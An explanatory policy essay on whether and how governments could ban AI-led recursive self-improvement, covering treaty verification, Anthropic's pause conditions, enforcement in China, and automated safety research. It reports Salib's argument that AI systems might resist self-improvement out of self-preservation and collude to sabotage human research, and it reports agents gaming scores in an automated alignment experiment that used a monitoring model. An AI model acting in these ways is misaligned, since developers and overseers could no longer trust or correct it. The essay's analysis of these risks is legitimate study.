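The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on the ozone layer to show that international limits are possible. The nuclear and biological treaties came into force during the Cold War, which is good evidence that hostile governments can agree to restrain themselves. The treaties are weaker evidence that governments could enforce a ban on AI improving AI, because enforcement depends on what inspectors can observe.

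A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can weigh a country's declared material, seal the containers and compare the amounts with the country's records. Missing material is a warning even if nobody has found a weapon. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI because inspectors can count them too, but a count does not show what the chips are being used for. Code is harder to account for because someone can copy it without removing the original.

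Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention oversee the destruction of declared stockpiles and visit ordinary chemical plants. Some of these plants could make ingredients for weapons as well as pesticides, so among treaties with inspections, this one is the closest precedent for inspecting AI research. But a chemist can identify a substance by testing a sample, while examining a training program can't prove whether a person or an AI system invented the method. The precedent is also limited because inspectors can count only the weapons they know about.

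The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has an advantage over the weapons treaties because scientists can detect a breach from outside the country responsible. In 2018 they reported that the banned gas CFC-11 was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected, and a year later they traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. AI research leaves no such trace. The nearest equivalent would be a surprisingly capable model, which outsiders would see only after the work was finished, and only if the company released it.

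The Biological Weapons Convention resembles the proposed ban most closely, because scientists can use the same laboratories and skills for medicine or for weapons. But it has no inspection body, which helped the Soviet Union violate it in secret. The precedents therefore offer more support for limits on chips and training runs than for a ban on a kind of research.

### Anthropic's conditions for a slowdown

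Anthropic itself raised the problem of verification in its document on recursive self-improvement, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark and published on 4 June 2026. The company wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development so that society and safety research could keep up.

Anthropic set several conditions for a pause. Well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. The company expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too.

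This proposal would pause frontier development in general, whether people or AI systems do the work, which makes it easier to check than a ban on AI-led research. But it does not specify whether a company could keep using its existing models to improve its software and data during the pause. If so, the company might end the pause with much better methods and be ready to train a far more capable model immediately.

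Anthropic thinks that even detecting a breach, which is a lower standard than verifying compliance, would be much harder than with other technologies. Training runs are easy to conceal and use general-purpose inputs. Developers would also have an enormous incentive to cheat, since whoever continued in secret could take the lead. The company cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, as evidence that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology. But it noted that such arrangements took decades to build, and added, "We don't have that long." A single laboratory could pause immediately on its own, but this would mainly change who was in the lead.

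Some critics doubted that Anthropic meant it. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the document appeared days after the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and that Anthropic did not answer questions about how the brake would work. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down. A promise to stop once everyone else has verifiably stopped hardly constrains a company while nobody can verify that others have stopped. Anthropic also promised to help build ways to verify this, and its progress on them would be a better test of its sincerity.

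Giansiracusa also called a slowdown "literally impossible". His example was Elon Musk rather than China, and he said Musk would never slow down. This objection is about willingness, which better inspection cannot change, and it suggests that a treaty's first difficulty might be getting American companies to agree.

### The reply from the Council on Foreign Relations

That June, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that takes no positions on policy, published a reply titled *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026). Goldstein thought Anthropic was right to issue the warning but had understated both the risks and the barriers to controlling them.

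Goldstein attributes four obstacles to Anthropic, but the fourth is his own addition. The first three are that governments have little time, older arms control is a poor model, and verification has to cover everyone in the race. The fourth is that a pause needs the cooperation of the companies that design and make chips. Anthropic wrote that computing power would set the pace of progress once AI systems built their successors, and Goldstein inferred that nobody could enforce a pause without monitoring the chip supply chain. This is reasonable for a pause in training, but monitoring chips would do less to enforce a ban on AI-led research.

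Goldstein's fifth obstacle is China, which Anthropic's document never mentions. He argues that the American lead depends mainly on better access to computing power, that China is determined to erase this lead, and that a global pause is impossible without Chinese cooperation. He thinks China has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American advantage.

Goldstein is right that an agreement needs China, but he offers no evidence for his view of its motives. Chinese scientists helped write the Beijing red lines, and a former vice foreign minister signed them. The United States is an obstacle too, since President Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN in September. But according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed the need for AI guardrails at a 2026 summit.

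### How a ban might fail in China

If China signed a treaty, it would still have to enforce it at home. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a red-team study, looks for weaknesses in how ControlAI's proposal might work there. It came out of a short research event that ControlAI helped host. The author argues from past cases in Chinese regulation and did not test the plan with officials or companies, so the study is better at identifying risks than at estimating how likely they are.

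The first doubt is about the independent regulators that *A Narrow Path* relies on to monitor self-improvement and shut down projects. The study argues that officials and favoured companies could press a Chinese regulator to overlook violations. In 2020, for example, China's securities regulator blocked the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. The study attributes the decision to pressure from the central authorities. The case shows that the state can stop a powerful company very quickly when its leaders want to, but it also suggests that a regulator might not act without their support.

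Local government is another weak point. Chinese officials are promoted for delivering growth and investment, so local officials may protect an AI company that brings both. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. An AI treaty could meet the same resistance in places that depend on data centres, such as Guizhou.

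The study also gives reasons to doubt that companies would police themselves. It describes how the retailer Pinduoduo put malware in its apps to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps, and argues that the internal bodies meant to restrain Chinese companies often lack the independence and technical skill to do so. Companies in any country would have an incentive to hide forbidden work from inspectors, but the author expects Chinese companies to be more willing to risk it because the law holds them liable less often and less predictably.

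Finally, China's national interest may change. China still struggles to make the most advanced chips in large numbers, so it has a reason to keep to a treaty that preserves its access to foreign suppliers. If it could make its own, it would have less to lose by leaving. Other states, including great powers, have left treaties that no longer suited them. The study cites North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States' from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Russia's from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

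### The civil nuclear model and other remedies

*Local Detours on a Narrow Path* recommends demanding competence, transparency and outside oversight instead of independence. Its model is China's civil nuclear industry, which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects alongside two Chinese bodies within Party-led ministries. The Chinese bodies are not independent, but foreign inspectors can check some of the facts themselves.

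This is a more realistic basis for a treaty than an independent regulator. However, because China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, the agency's inspectors visit only civilian sites that China has agreed to open. Under a similar arrangement, AI inspectors could verify what happened in declared laboratories but not in military ones. They would also need access to research records, whereas nuclear inspectors have material to measure.

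To deal with local resistance, the study suggests offering local officials training and equipment, which would also let the international body see what they were doing. Central inspection teams could bypass these officials, as they did with air pollution. The study also suggests using the Party committees that already exist inside many companies, if those committees cared about AI safety. They might learn about a project long before a regulator did, but they would answer to the Party and be no help to foreign governments if the Party had approved the project.

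The study proposes making the treaty worth keeping from the start, so that countries stay in it even if their interests change. Countries that stayed out or cheated would face sanctions and trade restrictions. Members would get advanced chips, a role in joint research and a share of the benefits from safe AI. The study recommends settling these terms at the outset because *A Narrow Path* doesn't address the danger of a country defecting until its second phase, after the main rules are in place.

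The author does not rule out an agreement with China, and suggests that the United States and the leading laboratories may now be the larger obstacle. A centralised state might enforce a ban more thoroughly than a democracy if its leaders supported it.

### How much time a response would have

Evidence of a violation is useless if it comes too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower, either of which could secretly keep developing AI. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, but it has less to learn as the gap closes. A leader that pauses therefore stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests, which should make a pause less frightening for the United States.

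In Gan's model, two countries can sustain an agreement when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than the country with less to gain would get from cooperating. This counts against a ban on AI-led research, because monitoring it means reading code and logs, which costs much more than counting chips to monitor a training cap. Two governments might therefore find it worthwhile to monitor a training cap but not a research ban.

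The time available to detect and stop a secret project also shrinks during the pause, because computing power keeps growing. Suppose a project needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, inspectors take four months to discover it, and governments take another four to act. The response would come four months before the project reached the frontier. A year later, a project with twice the computing power might need only six months, and the same response would come two months too late. In Gan's calibration, verified safety research by both countries extends the agreement to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, though these figures depend on the model's assumptions.

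Koopmanschap and Barten warn that as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities, more people could violate an agreement. Governments would therefore need to be able to verify a ban on AI-led research before there were too many capable computers to monitor.

Some countries might never join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the agreement could work without them, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could deter and detect violations. This would restrain a country that imports its chips, but not a great power with its own factories. Scher also considers stronger measures against violators, from sanctions to destroying infrastructure. A government would need very strong evidence before it attacked a rival's data centre, and violations of a research ban leave weaker evidence than violations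 of a training cap. Destroying the data centre also would not erase a new training method if the people who knew it had kept a copy.

The think tank IFP wants the American government to prepare before it decides whether to slow AI research. It proposes creating a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, offering prizes for useful inventions and building a fully verifiable data centre. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power without their cooperation. American officials would also use their talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare verification measures.

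IFP also recommends tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead and gain leverage over China. These aims could conflict, because the controls might push China to build its own chip industry sooner. That would weaken what *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* identifies as one of China's main reasons to comply with a treaty.

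## Whether to prohibit, limit or steer self-improvement

A ban that governments could verify might still be the wrong policy. Critics of *A Narrow Path* on LessWrong objected mainly to the burden on developers. Other objections are that the danger is overstated, that a less strict rule would be enough, and that a ban would stop work that makes AI safer.

### Whether an AI system would choose to improve itself

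The classic argument that self-improvement is dangerous assumes that an AI system with a goal would improve itself if it could, because a more capable system is better at reaching almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) argues that most such systems would have good reasons not to. He uses an AI system's "fears" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.

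He first claims that a more capable AI system threatens the system that built it, just as it threatens people. Suppose an AI system that makes paper clips was rewarded in training for bending metal and learned to value bending it. It uses the same rewards to train a better successor, which discovers that casting clips is more efficient and learns to value casting. The two systems now compete for metal, and the successor is stronger. Using the same rewards did not prevent this conflict, because a system can learn goals that differ from what its rewards measure. In one real experiment, a system rewarded only for opening chests also learned to value collecting keys, and kept collecting them after it had far more than it could use.

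Second, Salib expects AI systems to understand this danger before they can improve AI, and to be able to improve AI before they can solve alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals its maker intends. He reasons that the easiest abilities will come first. Most people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI system would therefore hold back from improving itself until it had solved alignment. He predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

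Third, Salib claims that AI systems that did not want self-improvement could cooperate to prevent it. A few systems that could inspect one another's code might keep an agreement more easily than rival companies. They might also sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs.

The second and third claims are much weaker when people order the work. A model does not need a goal of improving itself to write training code when a company asks for it. Salib accepts that people could use AI systems as tools to improve AI, and calls this a serious danger that his argument does not cover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people, AI agents and automated tests can form the loop together, so there might be no single system that faces the choice Salib describes.

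So far, models have helped with AI research despite understanding the risk that their successors pose to them. GPT-4 could already explain this risk when Salib wrote, and far more capable models now do a growing share of AI research. Conitzer, a computer scientist who studies game theory, asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch and then improve it, and it did both. This does not refute Salib, because the new model was much weaker than the system that made it and posed no threat to it. But if a capable model did refuse such work, its developer would probably treat the refusal as a fault and train it away.

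The first claim is stronger, and it supports the case for a ban. If an AI system cannot ensure that its successor shares its goals, a company that delegates building the successor to that system cannot be sure of the result either. The sabotage in the third claim is not reassuring, because a model that secretly corrupts research to protect itself is already out of its developer's control. Salib does not oppose regulation, but wants it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, deception and weapons. His argument is a good reason to aim a ban at the companies that order the research rather than at AI systems acting on their own initiative.

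### Research by people and AI together

Meta researchers Weston and Foerster propose in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) that developers aim to build AI that does research with people instead of replacing them.

In practice, developers would train models to collaborate on research, much as they now train them to code. They would need new tests of how well a model helps a person choose a problem, design an experiment or work out why an experiment failed. People would take part in every stage, including safety work and running experiments. Developers would judge models by the quality of the research, not by how many papers the models could produce without help.

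Weston and Foerster expect research by people and AI together to be faster as well as safer. Past breakthroughs came after many wrong turns, and they think people and AI have different strengths that would help find the next one. Taking part at each step would also give people more chances to change direction.

Co-improvement research would satisfy IDAIS's Beijing rule, because people would both approve it and assist with it. The systems it produced might still break the rule, which concerns what a system is "able to" do without people. Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to end, as self-improvement would, in a superintelligence that can improve itself. A model might break the rule well before then, since one that can help with every stage of research may be able to do all of it alone. A drafter who adopted co-improvement would still need to limit the systems it produced.

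Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought the goal was sensible but hard to achieve. In *Co-improving AI; RL dreams; AI labels might be annoying* (2025), he wondered whether the researchers were "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist". Anthropic later examined 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had models suggest a better next step. Another model, which was shown how each session ended, preferred the AI's suggestion 51% of the time when it came from the best model of November 2025, and 64% when it came from the best model of April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly, so this does not show that AI has better judgment overall, but it does suggest that people's advantage is shrinking.

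If people contribute less and less, a company that requires human participation will fall behind one that does not. That participation may also become a formality. Conitzer compares this to a judge who must decide on bail after software has labelled the defendant high-risk, and who might never go against the label. Co-improvement would therefore probably need a law that requires it and defines "human assistance", a term the Beijing scientists left undefined.

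### Holding back the leading laboratory

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately made the model less useful to outsiders developing frontier models. According to the model's system card, quoted in Willison (2026), these safeguards would be invisible to users and affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, Anthropic made the safeguards visible, but The Next Web (2026) reports that the restriction stayed.

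The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed the reverse. In a thread that Willison reproduces, he suggested that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote. Howard wants to open self-improvement to as many people as possible rather than slow it, but he argued that a company calling for a slowdown should start with itself. Fortune (2026) had just reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause. In November, campaigners against the company similarly accused it of inconsistency.

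The frontier could advance just as fast under Howard's rule as without it. Suppose that each laboratory's next model scores ten points more than the best model it may use. Laboratory A has a model that scores 100, and B has one that scores 90. If each uses its own model, A reaches 110 in the next round and 120 in the one after. Under Howard's rule, A has to use a 90-point model and reaches only 100 in the next round, but B uses A's best model and reaches 110. B is now the leader and has to stop using its best model, but A can use it and reaches 120.

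The rule would slow progress only if the leader were better than its rivals at turning a good model into a better one. This is plausible, since the leader may have more chips or better researchers. The rule would also stop a company from using its lead to extend it, which was Howard's other aim.

But the leader would be giving its rivals a tool that it could not use itself. The obvious way to avoid this is to keep its best model secret and release a weaker one, so that it is not ranked first. Outsiders would then have less access than before. To prevent this, inspectors would have to rank unreleased models too, and the leader would need some assurance that the next leader would also comply.

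Governments might not allow such wide access either, since Howard's "everyone else" would include Chinese laboratories. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The company suspended access for every customer to comply.

*Model access for third-parties* proposes, more narrowly, that outside safety researchers and auditors should have the same access as a company's own staff. This would let more people study and check the most capable models without helping competitors build better ones.

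### When companies would need a ban to stop

Whether companies would keep a voluntary promise depends on what each expects to gain and lose. Conitzer models two companies that each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A company that starts gains 1, and the first programme does expected damage *r* to each company. In one version, a second programme doubles the damage. In the other, it adds none, perhaps because self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does.

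| Expected damage *r* | Two programmes do twice the damage | One programme does all the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Both start, though both would be better off if neither did | Both start and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither starts | Both start or neither does, depending on what each expects |

The case in which both companies start and both lose is a prisoner's dilemma. A ban would then need inspectors and penalties, because each company would gain by breaking a promise not to start, no matter what the other did.

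The last case in the table is easier to solve. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights candles, the other is no safer for going without. A company in this position has a reason to match its rival, whether the rival starts or holds back. A reliable way for the companies to check on each other might be enough, even with weak penalties.

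The model leaves out two reasons for a ban. Companies disagree about the risk, so a company that estimates *r* at 1/4 will start even if the true value is 3/2, and the others will share the damage. The payoffs also omit everyone outside the two companies, so a government may have good reason to forbid a programme that both companies expect to profit from.

### What a ban could cost safety research

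AI agents can also do research that makes models safer. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) reports an experiment on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests for harmful help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Software then scored the model on three to five safety tests, and the agents shared their results and tried again. They could not use a stronger model's answers as training data, and a monitoring model checked their code for violations. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, and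 kept one safety test hidden to check whether the improvements were real.

The top-scoring method improved performance on the hidden test for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, which counts against Weston and Foerster's hopes for collaboration, at least on tasks that software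 can score.

A second experiment came closer to self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released version of Opus 4.8, closed 72%.

*A Narrow Path* would forbid both experiments if making a model safer counts as improving it, because in each, one trained system gave another considerable help. The Beijing rule would allow the work on small models, which are weaker than the agents that trained them. It might forbid the second experiment, because Opus 4.8 is more capable than Sonnet 5 and people gave little help once the work began. Unless one approval was enough for a whole run, ControlAI's British bill could cover both experiments, because the agents chose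 the training methods in the first and designed the training data in the second.

Losing this kind of work would do real harm. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* predicts that automated researchers will do a huge amount of work on the methods people need for evaluating AI, such as ways to detect a model hiding its aims.

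### Whether an exemption could stay narrow

The simplest exemption would allow any research whose purpose is safety, but it would be easy to abuse. Chen and colleagues' agents raise whatever scores their operators choose, so a company could use the same agents to make models more capable by replacing the deception tests with programming tests. Some safety work also has commercial value, since customers prefer a model that invents fewer facts. *Automation collapse* warns that automated safety research may overlap extensively with work on riskier models, and proposes that developers make the case that this research is safe before they begin it.

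A limit on results would be harder to evade. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model much less capable, and an exemption would also have to reject methods that made it more capable. This would require larger tests than theirs. The methods passed even though instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and a gain of the same size could go unnoticed just as easily.

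The law could also restrict the agents to working on small models and leave people to apply successful methods to frontier models. This would keep most of the benefit of the first experiment but rule out the second. The restriction is sensible because if an AI system may train a stronger one for safety, only the stated purpose distinguishes that work from what the ban forbids.

The kind of task matters as well. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues from Britain's AI Security Institute warn about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding whether all the evidence together shows that the next model is safe. They argue that agents could get this wrong without trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents with the same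 weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so a hundred studies that agree could be much weaker evidence than they seem.

Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing failures that software can measure. Even so, they found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that re-ran the same method to get a better score by chance. An exemption could cover work whose results people can check, and require people to make the final judgment on whether a new model is safe. Conitzer calls reliance on fully automated alignment research a "Hail Mary", because people would do no more alignment work after building the AI that does it.

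A ban with a narrow exemption for safety research might do more for safety than no ban. Chen and colleagues worry that automated safety research will improve more slowly than automated capabilities research, where results are easier to measure. Under such a ban, agents could speed up safety research but not other AI research.

### The benefits, and a danger that nobody could undo

Opponents of a ban point to the benefits that faster AI research could bring. Anthropic writes that AI able to build itself could bring enormous good in science and health care, but might also raise the risk of people losing control of AI. The company cites early signs of what capable AI can do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand, work the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing,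 Anthropic's security programme, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software.

These benefits would remain under a ban because the models already exist. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if AI stopped improving now. A ban would postpone the further benefits of better models, which are harder to estimate. Some of those would come slowly even without a ban. Conitzer quotes Anthropic's observation that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use".

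Other opponents think the danger is overstated. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that as companies add more agents and computing power, they will waste more of the effort, so progress will be closer to linear than explosive. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) agrees that physical work such as making chips would slow self-improvement, but says the dynamics of self-improvement are poorly understood and does not rule out extremely fast growth. If such friction keeps self-improvement slow enough to be safe, it also reduces the benefits that a ban would delay, which weakens the case against a ban.

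Defenders of a ban answer that a government can lift an unnecessary ban and companies can resume the research a few years late, but people who lose control of a self-improving system may never regain it. Bowkis and colleagues note that later experiments correct earlier errors in most sciences. In alignment, however, a company that wrongly judged a model safe could release it before anyone found the mistake.

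This is a strong argument, but it does not justify every ban. Suppose a ban delays the benefits of automated research by ten years and lowers the chance of a permanent disaster by one percentage point. The ban is worthwhile if the disaster would destroy more than 1,000 years of those benefits. If the ban lowers the chance by five points, the threshold drops to 200 years. If researchers learn nothing during the ban and the risk is the same afterwards, the ban only postpones that risk. Its value therefore depends heavily on what safety researchers achieve while it lasts, so a workable exemption for them becomes more important.

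The government would also have to decide when to lift the ban. In October 2026, at an event held by the nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI.

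Conitzer thinks their conditions varied so widely because they were picturing different outcomes. Some imagined a stronger version of present AI, others machines that ran factories and built new ones, and others systems whose thinking people could not follow at all. Better computer security might be enough to prepare for a stronger version of present AI, but it would do little about a system nobody could understand. So two regulators who both promised to keep a ban "until it is safe" could lift it decades apart.
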